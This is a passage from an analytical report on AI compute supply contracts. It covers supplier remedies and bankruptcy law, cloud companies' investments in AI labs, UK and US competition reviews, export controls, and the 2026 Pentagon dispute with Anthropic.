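In a shortage, the first remedy costs the supplier least and is easiest for the customer to accept, because a lab that cancels still needs the chips. A lawsuit would seldom cover the lab's largest loss, its lost sales, because cloud contracts commonly exclude damages for them.

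Klein, Crawford and Alchian argued that companies often avoid hold-up by buying the business they depend on. CoreWeave tried this in July 2025, when it agreed to buy Core Scientific, the developer of the Denton site, for about $9 billion. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the deal in October. The purchase would have given CoreWeave control over the building work and ended its rent payments to another company, but it would not have prevented delays caused by weather.

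### Capacity that Microsoft did not take

Microsoft, CoreWeave's largest customer, had earlier wanted less compute from the company. Ludlow reports that Microsoft provided nearly two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024.

In March 2025 the Financial Times reported that Microsoft had dropped some of its agreements with CoreWeave over late deliveries. CoreWeave denied that any customer had cancelled a contract or abandoned a commitment. Semafor then reported that Microsoft had declined an option to buy almost $12 billion of additional capacity, and that OpenAI had taken it instead.

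Microsoft would have owed CoreWeave damages for abandoning a firm commitment without good reason, but it could decline an option for free. If Semafor was right that Microsoft held an option, CoreWeave had carried the risk that Microsoft would not want the capacity.

CoreWeave lost little, because OpenAI wanted the capacity at about the same total price. But CoreWeave exchanged one of the world's most creditworthy customers for a company that was losing money, so the new contract was worth somewhat less than the similar price suggests.

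### Nvidia's promise to buy the rest

CoreWeave also has an agreement through 2032 that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave's customers do not use, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025).

Nvidia's promise weakens a customer's threat to leave, because CoreWeave can sell Nvidia some of the abandoned capacity. But $6.3 billion is little more than a quarter of what OpenAI may spend with CoreWeave, whose whole backlog has since grown to $132.5 billion, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). If $6.3 billion is the most Nvidia must pay, the guarantee could cover the loss of a small customer, but only part of the loss of a large one.

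Nvidia would probably have to honor its $6.3 billion guarantee to CoreWeave when its own chip sales were down, because AI companies would leave CoreWeave's chips unused mainly when demand for compute had fallen. Nvidia has enough money to absorb that amount, but a much larger guarantee would make CoreWeave's safety depend on the same demand that its customers rely on to pay their bills.

### What a supplier can recover

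If a lab stops paying, the supplier can claim the money it would have received, minus what it earns by renting the capacity to someone else and any running costs it saves.

Suppose the invented lab that rents 400 megawatts at $10 million per megawatt per year stops paying with three years and $12 billion left on its contract. The supplier needs six months to find another customer, who pays only $7 million per megawatt per year because demand has fallen. The supplier earns $7 billion from that customer over the remaining two and a half years, so its claim against the lab is $5 billion, leaving aside interest and saved electricity.

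A solvent lab would have to pay that $5 billion, so the supplier would receive the full contract price. A bankrupt lab might pay its ordinary creditors 20 cents on the dollar. The supplier would then receive $1 billion from the lab and $8 billion in total, a third less.

In a shortage, the supplier might find a new customer within a month at $12 million per megawatt. It would then earn $14 billion, more than the lab had promised, so it would have no claim for lost rent.

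OpenAI's suppliers might recover more than 20 percent of their claims, since it had almost no other large creditors in early 2026. *OpenAI's light balance sheet faces a hard IPO look* (Dina, 2026) cites figures from The Information showing that OpenAI had no debt and less than $750 million of lease liabilities at the end of March. But it had about $665 billion of purchase commitments, mostly for compute. If OpenAI failed, Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon would claim damages from the same limited assets. They would also be looking for new customers at the same time, which would lower the price each could get and increase the damages each was owed.

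### If the lab goes bankrupt

CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI allows CoreWeave to terminate if OpenAI enters bankruptcy, but US law would probably prevent it from using that right. Section 365 of the Bankruptcy Code generally overrides clauses that end an unfinished contract because one side is insolvent or has filed for bankruptcy. A separate rule, the automatic stay, stops creditors from collecting old debts or cancelling contracts without the court's permission.

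A lab that wanted to keep operating would probably file under Chapter 11, which allows a company to reorganize. The process would then run roughly as follows:

1. The lab files. Its suppliers normally have to keep providing the service, and the lab has to pay for what it uses from then on ahead of most older debts.
2. The lab decides which contracts to keep. It can usually wait until the court approves its reorganization plan, though a supplier may ask the court to set an earlier deadline.
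3. To keep a contract, the lab must pay what it already owes under it and show that it can pay in future. It may also be able to sell the contract to another company, even if the contract forbids this.
4. If it rejects a contract, the law treats that as a breach. The supplier gets its machines back and joins the ordinary creditors with a claim for damages.

The lab can keep contracts priced below the market and reject those priced above it, but a supplier has no similar choice while the lab decides.

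The ban on termination clauses has exceptions, including one for contracts to lend money or provide other "financial accommodations". CoreWeave might argue that this exception covers its March 2025 agreement, under which OpenAI seems to pay its bills about a year late. Courts usually read the exception narrowly and do not apply it just because a supplier gives its customer time to pay, so the argument would probably fail.

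Because of those slow payments, OpenAI would also owe CoreWeave a large sum for past service. The March deal averages about $2.4 billion a year, and CoreWeave might have provided a full year of service without payment. OpenAI would have to pay that debt in full if it kept the contract, but if it rejected the contract, the debt would become part of CoreWeave's ordinary claim.

Bankruptcy law protects only contracts that still exist when the lab files. If CoreWeave had already terminated over unpaid bills, OpenAI could not revive the agreement by filing. This gives CoreWeave a reason to send notice of a breach early, and OpenAI a reason to file before the time to fix the breach runs out.

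When a customer goes bankrupt, the owner of a rented building is in a weaker position than a cloud company, because the Bankruptcy Code limits claims for future rent but not claims for computing services. A landlord can claim rent for one year or for 15 percent of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to three years' rent. With 20 years left on a lease, the limit is about three years' rent. Anthropic Direct has building contracts of that length, and the limit would probably apply to those that count as leases of real property.

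A supplier can fail as well. CoreWeave's interest bill of $846 million in the third quarter of 2026 equaled about 23 percent of its revenue. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) quotes an analyst who called the company "a structurally challenged business". If CoreWeave went bankrupt, it could reject a contract whose price was too low, leaving the lab with a claim for money instead of the chips it needed. Lenders with rights over the chips would be paid before the lab. A building's tenant has more protection, because it can usually stay for the rest of the term even if a bankrupt landlord rejects the lease.

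### Who can press for better terms?

These legal rules set the limits of what a struggling lab can ask for. Suppose it tells its supplier that it can no longer pay the full price p. The supplier can earn an average of a per megawatt from other customers, counting the months when the machines stand idle, and would recover a fraction r of its damages from the lab. It does better to accept the lab's offer than to evict it if the offer is higher than

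a + r × (p − a).

In the invented example, p is $10 million. The supplier earns $7 billion from 400 megawatts over three years, so a is about $5.8 million, and r is 0.2. The supplier should accept anything above about $6.7 million, so the lab could get a discount of up to a third if the supplier believed the lab would otherwise go bankrupt.

A lab that can clearly afford to pay has no such leverage, because r is close to 1 and the supplier can recover the full price. Bankruptcy would also drive away customers and staff, so a healthy lab could not convincingly threaten it to get a lower price. It can still offer something in exchange for better terms, as Microsoft and OpenAI have done each time they rewrote their agreement.

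In late 2026, a shortage of compute protects suppliers even when a customer is financially weak. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings* reports that Oracle had 97.9 percent of its GPUs in use and was renewing or reselling GPU capacity at prices 20 percent above earlier contracts. If a small customer defaulted, Oracle could probably replace it and charge more.

Suppliers have used the shortage to make new customers carry more of the risk. Most of the growth in Oracle's backlog in the six months to May 2026 came from contracts under which customers paid for the GPUs in advance or supplied their own. If such a customer leaves, Oracle is left with an empty building but has not spent its own money on the chips. CoreWeave received $2.1 billion of customer advances in the third quarter of 2026 and expects $9 billion of prepayments. By contrast, CoreWeave apparently extended credit to OpenAI in their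 March 2025 agreement. CoreWeave's need for cash explains part of the change, but customers would probably not pay in advance if they could easily rent elsewhere.

OpenAI could be hard to replace as a customer even during a shortage of computing power. If Oracle offered 4.5 gigawatts to other customers at once, the price would fall well below what it gets for small blocks. Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two CEOs, says Oracle can reassign computing power "very quickly", which is plausible for the capacity a typical customer gives up but much less so for several gigawatts.

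Oracle also has more to lose than CoreWeave, because OpenAI makes up roughly half of Oracle's backlog but at most 17 percent of CoreWeave's. If OpenAI asked both for a discount in a slump, CoreWeave could refuse more easily, provided its lenders gave it time to find other customers. Oracle would have to weigh the discount against the cost of gigawatts of empty data centers and many more years of rent.

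If OpenAI cannot pay, it is probably already too large for Oracle to hold it to the full price. Oracle's strongest protection is to limit how much it builds before OpenAI has shown it can pay for the previous site. The reported delays may help, even though they cost Oracle revenue, because Oracle can still redesign any site it has not yet leased or equipped, or offer it to another customer.

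## What further power does a supplier gain by investing in the lab?

If OpenAI failed, Oracle would lose a customer, while Microsoft would lose both a customer and an investment that was worth about $135 billion in October 2025. Amazon and Google are similarly exposed to Anthropic. Their shares give them almost no votes, but each investment came with other rights, some of which give a supplier more power than a supply contract would.

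### How the money circulates

The supplier buys shares in the lab or lends it money, and the lab promises to spend money on the supplier's cloud. In 2023 Amazon agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years. Google invested about $2.55 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. These figures come from press reports collected in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the US competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission. The staff call the pattern "circular spending".

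Suppose a supplier buys $5 billion of new shares in a lab. The lab spends all of it on the supplier's cloud, which costs the supplier $3 billion to provide. The supplier has paid $3 billion for $5 billion of shares. In general, if it invests I, the lab spends a fraction s of that with the supplier, and the supplier's profit margin is m, the shares cost it

I × (1 − s × m).

The discount is real only if the investment brought in business the supplier would not otherwise have had. During a shortage, the supplier could have rented the same chips to someone else at a similar profit, so it gains little extra by investing. It gains more in a slump, when other customers are scarce.

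At least one cloud company has said publicly that different teams negotiate its investments and its cloud contracts, but FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One company listed a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. Another noted that it risked little by building capacity for its partner, because it could resell that capacity or use it itself.

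By 2026 the labs' spending commitments to cloud providers had far outgrown the providers' investments in them. According to Zinner, Amazon bought about $5 billion of Anthropic shares under an agreement signed in April and offered to invest up to $15 billion more. Together, these investments would cover less than a fifth of the $110 billion minimum that Anthropic owes Amazon. Customers and other investors have to provide the rest. OpenAI's arrangement with Amazon is more circular, since Amazon's $50 billion investment could cover more than a third of the $138 billion that OpenAI agreed to spend.

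The investments also affect the suppliers' reported profits. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on Anthropic in the first three months of 2026. Amazon's first $8 billion of investments in the lab had grown to about $74 billion on paper.

### Shares without votes

A large shareholder can usually vote on directors and on major decisions such as mergers, and may also have a board seat or a veto. Amazon and Google have very little such power at Anthropic. Anthropic's Class N shares, held mainly by its "strategic business partners", carry no votes except where the law requires them. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic elects most of the board, and a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Class N shares generally gain votes if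 the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer, but the founders could still outvote that buyer.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the two companies' expected stakes after Anthropic's share sales in November. Their agreements with Anthropic cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent. Amazon's projected stake exceeds its cap, possibly because Amazon waived it, as either investor can, or because the cap is based on a different way of counting shares.

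A cap that the investor can waive does little to protect Anthropic. It more likely serves the investor, perhaps by keeping its stake below a size that would draw regulators' attention or change how it accounts for the investment. The caps also apply only to shares. If converting a loan would take Amazon or Google over its cap, the part above the cap remains an interest-free loan.

Owning shares gives a supplier some reason to treat the lab well. At the $965 billion valuation that Nolan reports, Amazon's 14.7 percent stake in Anthropic would be worth about $142 billion, more than Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon. If an outage at Amazon cut Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon's stake would lose about $14 billion.

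The shares give the lab much weaker protection against high prices. If Amazon charged Anthropic an extra $1 billion and Anthropic's value fell by the same amount, Amazon would lose only $147 million on its shares, for a net gain of $853 million.

### Loans and money in stages

Amazon and Google have more influence over the money they have not yet paid:

- **Amazon's $15 billion** becomes available in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic meets milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. Since Anthropic is now a listed company, Amazon receives shares when Anthropic draws the money, up to the cap.
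- **Google's $20 billion** is available on request until December 2030, if Anthropic meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies. Google can postpone the part tied to revenue. It also had an option to buy shares alongside the public offering, which would reduce the $20 billion by up to half.

These amounts come from Zinner's account of the October prospectus. Press reports in the spring gave higher figures of up to $20 billion more from Amazon and $30 billion from Google. The two companies may have paid some of the money in the meantime, but that is a guess.

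Amazon's milestones reward Anthropic for expanding on Amazon's cloud. But if Amazon delivers chips late, Anthropic might miss a milestone and have to wait for both the chips and the money. The published accounts do not show whether the agreement prevents this.

Google has tied investment in Anthropic to revenue targets, so the money is least dependable when Anthropic would need it most. In a slump, Anthropic could miss the targets while still owing its suppliers their minimum payments. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past.

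Neither investor currently gains much leverage by withholding money, because their two offers total at most $35 billion and Anthropic had about $250 billion after its share sales. The offers would matter more if Anthropic had spent most of that money and other investors had lost interest.

Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans that it could not convert into shares without exceeding its cap. When the loans fall due, Anthropic can repay them in cash, or Amazon can choose to "set off" the debt against money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial agreements. If Amazon owes Anthropic $2 billion for sales of Claude, for example, it could keep that money and reduce the loan to $4.2 billion.

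This right protects Amazon if Anthropic runs short of cash. Other lenders would have to wait for payment, while Amazon could keep money it already had, and Anthropic would lose that income when it most needed it. US bankruptcy law generally preserves such rights, subject to the automatic stay.

### Microsoft's veto at OpenAI

Microsoft owned roughly 27 percent of OpenAI after its October 2025 reorganization, according to OpenAI. Without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, Microsoft's stake would have been 32.5 percent. OpenAI has since issued more shares, including to Amazon, so Microsoft's percentage has probably fallen further unless it bought more.

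Microsoft has never had formal control of OpenAI. The 2019 and 2021 agreements gave it the right to appoint a director to the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did. It gained a nonvoting observer seat in December 2023 and gave it up the following July. *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, describes Microsoft's voting rights as typical protections for a financial investor.

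One such protection, the right to approve OpenAI's 2025 reorganization, helped Microsoft win the $250 billion Azure commitment. OpenAI had told the CMA in October 2024 that Microsoft had an incentive to use the proposed reorganization to increase its influence. The CMA thought using an investor's right in this way was consistent with a high degree of influence.

Microsoft probably would not have had such a strong position if it had only supplied OpenAI with compute. By the autumn of 2025, OpenAI could get chips from other suppliers, but it still needed Microsoft's consent.

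### What the FTC staff saw

The FTC has the clearest outside view of what a supplier gains from these investments. In January 2024 it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over their partnership agreements, including side letters, and their internal analyses of the deals. FTC staff studied material submitted through September 2024 and published their report in January 2025. They removed many names and details to protect business secrets, so a typical finding is that "at least one" partnership contained a certain right.

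Consultation rights were common but varied in strength. At least one partnership let the cloud company's senior executives advise the lab, and at least one required the lab to give notice of important decisions. The staff noted that some companies used these rights more than others.

Some agreements also restricted how the lab released its models. One effectively prevented the lab from offering a new model through its own API before the model was available on its partner's cloud. The lab also could not offer substantially better models on its own service to attract customers.

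The staff's findings on information are more striking. Documents that the FTC obtained show how much a supplier can learn about a lab it invests in:

- One cloud company saw weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its partner, and at least one could see how many customers used the lab's own API. In at least one case the contract required the lab to share financial and performance data.
- One called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" into the future needs of AI infrastructure.
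- At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.
- At least one partnership placed employees of one company in the other's teams. One of the companies called these employees "the primary vehicle" for sharing technology and intellectual property.

One cloud company described its partnership as a bridge until its own model could compete. Any cloud company can see how much capacity a customer uses, but the staff thought a supplier might need a partnership to get data on a lab's own API. CoreWeave is not allowed to look at what OpenAI stores or runs on its machines.

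The labs also benefited, through engineering help, access to the cloud companies' customers and discounts that were sometimes much larger than the advertised ones. But the staff warned that spending commitments and specialized chips could make it hard for labs to leave their cloud providers. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its services to Azure, and a change to its public code suggests that it was still moving in December 2020.

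The report does not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the staff did not try to measure the effect on competition. The commissioners also disagreed about its predictions of harm. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) supported publication but objected to the chapter on possible harms, arguing that three partnerships were too few to support broad conclusions. He advised readers to skip that chapter. His criticism does not apply to the findings about the contracts.

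### The UK test for influence

The CMA asked a narrower legal question, which was whether any of the partnerships counted as a merger. It can review a completed deal only under these conditions:

1. The two businesses have come under common ownership or control.
2. The target's UK sales exceed a threshold, which was £70 million in 2024, or the two companies together supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK.
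3. The CMA acts within four months of the deal or of learning the important facts about it, whichever is later.

"Control" has an unusually broad meaning here, with three levels. The lowest is "material influence", the ability to materially affect a company's strategy and commercial goals. The next is de facto control, the ability to decide them. The highest is a controlling interest, such as a majority of the votes. A deal can also qualify if the buyer moves up a level.

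A supplier can have material influence over a lab without owning any shares. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that a compute contract may be enough if it makes the lab so dependent on the supplier that the supplier can influence the lab's commercial policy. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA had spent several years testing the limits of material influence in cases about minority shareholdings, and that the AI partnerships let it consider contracts too.

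| Partnership | Decision | Did the supplier have influence? | Why the case ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | The CMA did not decide | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google–Anthropic | November 2024 | No material influence | The first condition was not met |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | A high degree of material influence, but not de facto control | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 |

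Amazon and Google both had the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The CMA accepted in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that such rights could contribute to material influence, but noted that other investors had the same or similar rights. Google had no votes or board seat, and its supply of compute was not exclusive. The first version of its side letter dated from October 2022, but the CMA learned of the rights only in April 2024, during the Amazon inquiry.

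Compute mattered most in the Microsoft case. The CMA found that Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute supply let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. The supply arrangements had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its products and to work with companies that used other clouds. The CMA redacted most of the details.

OpenAI changed its account during the inquiry. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had no material influence over it. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position in relation to five critical inputs, which the CMA calls "potential levers", and later gave examples of how Microsoft had used them. OpenAI was negotiating with Microsoft at the time, so it had a reason to stress its dependence, but the CMA also relied on internal documents from both companies.

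The CMA had opened the case after OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. Microsoft, which had less than an hour's notice, offered jobs to Altman and any employee who wanted to follow him, and he was back as CEO within days. The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's own executives and staff also played important parts.

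Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had held material influence since 2019. This helped its case because it was too late for the CMA to review influence acquired that long ago. As the law firm Macfarlanes explains, the CMA could consider only whether Microsoft had since gained a higher level of control. It decided that Microsoft had not, partly because Microsoft had loosened its exclusive right to supply compute in January 2025, six weeks before the decision.

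### Too early, then too late

In May 2024, before these decisions, the free-expression group Article 19 warned the CMA that large technology companies "carefully structured deals to avoid scrutiny" (Article 19, 2024). It feared that partnerships would bring young AI companies under the control of the firms they might otherwise challenge. Campaigners, including the group Foxglove in the Microsoft case, also criticized the outcomes, according to National Technology News' *UK competition regulator drops probe into Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

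The decisions reveal a gap in the rules, though they do not prove that the companies designed their deals to escape review. The CMA saw no reason to investigate Microsoft in 2019, when OpenAI was not selling anything in the UK. By the time OpenAI had become important, the deadline for investigating had passed. Anthropic was still too small in 2024 for the CMA to rule on Amazon's influence. A supplier can therefore gain influence while a lab is small and keep it as the lab grows, unless a later change gives the CMA a new reason to act.

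The companies and their allies replied that the partnerships helped new competitors. CCIA (2024), a technology industry association, argued that Amazon held only a minority stake in Anthropic, had no exclusivity and could not materially influence the company. After the regulator cleared the partnership, Amazon said its investment was helping to "spur entry and competition" (Jersey Evening Post, *Competition regulator clears Amazon’s partnership with AI firm Anthropic*). After the Google decision, Anthropic told the press that it was an independent company, the East Anglian Daily Times reported. Microsoft pointed to OpenAI's partnership with Apple as evidence that OpenAI made its own choices.

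Anthropic has since added Microsoft, SpaceX and others as suppliers, which supports part of this reply. The reply was weaker for OpenAI, which for years could not buy compute from anyone but Microsoft. The CMA said that its lack of jurisdiction over the Microsoft partnership did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

Reactions to the FTC report were also divided in the United States. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* dismissed the study, saying it had found nothing disturbing. Ferguson, who became the agency's chair days after publication, had called for vigilance against large technology companies that control AI innovators to blunt competition, but had also warned against rushing to regulate AI. In August 2025, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* still considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain.

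In January 2025 a separate inquiry by the UK's CMA into the cloud market as a whole provisionally found that Microsoft, Amazon and Google had strong positions in the supply of AI compute. Its final report that July recommended that the CMA consider special competition rules for Amazon and Microsoft. The CMA could apply such rules to a cloud company's conduct without having to prove that the company had acquired influence over a lab.

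The Amazon–Anthropic case ended because Anthropic's UK sales were too low, but they are probably high enough now. The UK raised the sales threshold to £100 million in 2025, which is only about 0.2 percent of Anthropic's annualized revenue of $68 billion. The CMA would still have to show that Amazon had recently gained material influence over Anthropic. Amazon's larger stake and the $110.0 billion commitment would support that finding, while Anthropic's many other suppliers would count against it.

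## Can a government override the contract?

The UK's competition regulator could ask only whether a supplier had gained influence over a lab. Other public authorities can stop a supplier from serving a customer, make a lab withdraw a model, or require that their own orders for computing capacity be filled first.

The mildest of these powers barely conflicts with the contract. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, lets CoreWeave suspend service when a binding court or regulatory order requires it. A lab would gain little by leaving out such a clause, because no company can validly promise to disobey the law.

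### Export controls

Export controls let the US Commerce Department require a license before goods, software or technical knowledge are sent abroad or shared with a foreign national. On June 12, 2026, the department used these controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the control.

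The order restricted models and not compute because export law applies to items that might reach a foreigner. A model can reach users anywhere within seconds, but nothing leaves the country when Amazon runs chips in an American data center for an American company. Anthropic could therefore keep using its rented chips for research and older models.

The lab still had to pay for its contracted compute, so an export order can hurt a lab badly without changing its contracts. A gap of less than three weeks was bearable, but a year-long ban might not be.

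A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, directly affects compute contracts. It requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries to use them without importing them. The data center's owner now has to know who its customers are before signing a contract, and without a license it may be unable to perform a large contract with a Chinese lab. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot, a Chinese lab, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it entirely loses access to rented chips abroad.

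OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so the rule does not target their contracts. But if the license requirement covers every advanced chip at a site, an American lab renting there will want to know who the other tenants are.

### The Pentagon's ban on doing business with Anthropic

A government can also pressure a lab's suppliers through what it buys from them. The US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, tried this in 2026 after a dispute about how the military could use Claude.

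According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had supplied Claude to the military on terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause, and Anthropic refused.

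Hegseth's department was already discussing a penalty that would force companies wanting military business to cut ties with Anthropic, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (February 16, 2026). A senior official quoted in the article said the department would make the lab "pay a price".

On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth wrote on X that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". On March 3, he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the designation, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

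These actions had very different consequences for Anthropic's compute:

| Action | What it prohibited | Would it stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic? | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's technology | No | A California court ruled that agencies violated Anthropic's rights by following it |
| Hegseth's post | Any commercial activity between military suppliers and Anthropic | Yes, if read literally | The government concedes that no statute supports it |
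| Designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Anthropic's products in purchases for national security systems | No | The California court ruled it unlawful |
| Designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Anthropic's products in the department's supply chain | No | An appeals court in Washington upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's post was the serious threat to Anthropic's compute. Renting chips to Anthropic is a commercial activity, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft all supply the military, so each would have had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic could survive without its military contract, worth up to $200 million over two years, but not without its three main cloud suppliers.

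The formal designations are much narrower because they cover what the military buys. Amazon may not supply Claude to the Department of War or use it in the department's projects. But when Amazon rents chips to Anthropic, Anthropic is the customer, and none of its products enters a military system. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an April 2026 order, the D.C. Circuit noted that the department had not stopped contractors from using Claude in work for other customers.

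The government soon stopped defending the broader ban. Its lawyer, Eric Hamilton, told a judge on March 24 that Hegseth's post had no legal effect, according to S&P Global. But the government would not agree to a court order blocking that part of the post, and Hegseth never withdrew it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, had called the ban "flatly illegal" in *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

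A supplier that obeyed the post could have breached its contract with Anthropic. If that contract resembled CoreWeave's with OpenAI, a post without legal force would not have entitled the supplier to suspend service.

### How the cloud companies responded

An unlawful ban can still work if companies are afraid to ignore it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, pointed out that the department could enforce the ban by quietly giving future contracts to other companies. Amazon would have found it hard to prove why it had lost a bid.

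The suppliers Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia did not respond when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked for comment. A few days later, a coalition that included Amazon and Nvidia wrote to Hegseth in support of Anthropic, according to a Reuters report relayed by the website Dear Hueman. Four technology trade associations also filed a brief on Anthropic's side.

The suppliers' contracts are better evidence of how seriously they took the threat. Google signed its current agreement with Anthropic in March, when the ban was either still in force or had just been blocked. Amazon followed in April and SpaceX, which launches military satellites, in May. No supplier is publicly known to have cut off Anthropic's compute because of the dispute.

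By April a court order protected these companies, so their later contracts are weaker evidence of courage than Google's is. They also had strong financial reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, which Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have shared since 2022, has a ceiling of $9 billion. Anthropic had $54.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of 2025, and Amazon and Google owned large stakes in the company. A smaller supplier that depended on military work might have dropped Anthropic.

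Anthropic's customers were more nervous. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude with a competing model for a government contract. Anthropic told the California court that the full measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Pressure on customers can therefore leave a lab less able to pay for compute, even if every supplier stays.

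### Two courts, two laws

Anthropic had to sue in two places because each law has its own procedure for court challenges. In California, Lin blocked Trump's and Hegseth's directives and the section 3252 designation on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. She also found that section 3252 was aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, which does not describe a company arguing openly over contract terms.

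The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached a different result under section 4713. In April it refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, because it did not want to force the military to keep using an unwanted supplier during a conflict. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the court upheld the designation two to one on September 25.

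The disagreement comes partly from the statutes' wording. Section 3252 refers to an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while section 4713 also covers those who "manipulate" one. The majority decided that manipulation does not require bad intentions and that what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate, deceptive subversion.

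The wording does not fully explain the courts' different rulings. Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, but the D.C. Circuit found that Hegseth had stayed within constitutional limits, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the court had not answered by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government's appeal against Lin's March order had been on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

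Neither decision allows the department to stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic. But the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could affect cloud companies' own dealings with the military. Henderson warned that a contractor now counts as a risk if it can enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable. If Amazon kept a right to suspend military customers for misuse, the department could argue that this right threatened its access to the system. This danger follows fairly directly from the majority's definition, though CCIA, whose side lost, has an interest in stressing it.

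### Priority orders

On February 24 the Pentagon also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Lin noted that this contradicted Hegseth's claim three days later that Anthropic was a danger, because using the act would have treated the company as essential to national security.

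Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and has to renew its main powers periodically. The act lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and to perform them before any others. The president can also allocate materials, services and facilities, but must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its general civilian distribution.

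Suppose the military needs 100 megawatts of AI chips, and a cloud company has promised all its capacity to labs. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a priority order would work roughly like this:

1. The military places a "rated" order, which states that it has priority under the act and gives a delivery date.
2. The company normally has to accept if it sells that kind of service and the military meets its usual terms. It may not refuse because it has promised the chips to someone else, or charge more than it would charge for a comparable ordinary order.
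3. If it cannot deliver on time, it offers the earliest date it can meet.
4. It postpones ordinary customers' orders as far as necessary to meet the agreed date.

Willful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000.

The military's order would come first, but the cloud company would still have some choice about how to free up the 100 megawatts. It could delay one lab, spread the loss among several customers or use fewer chips for its own products.

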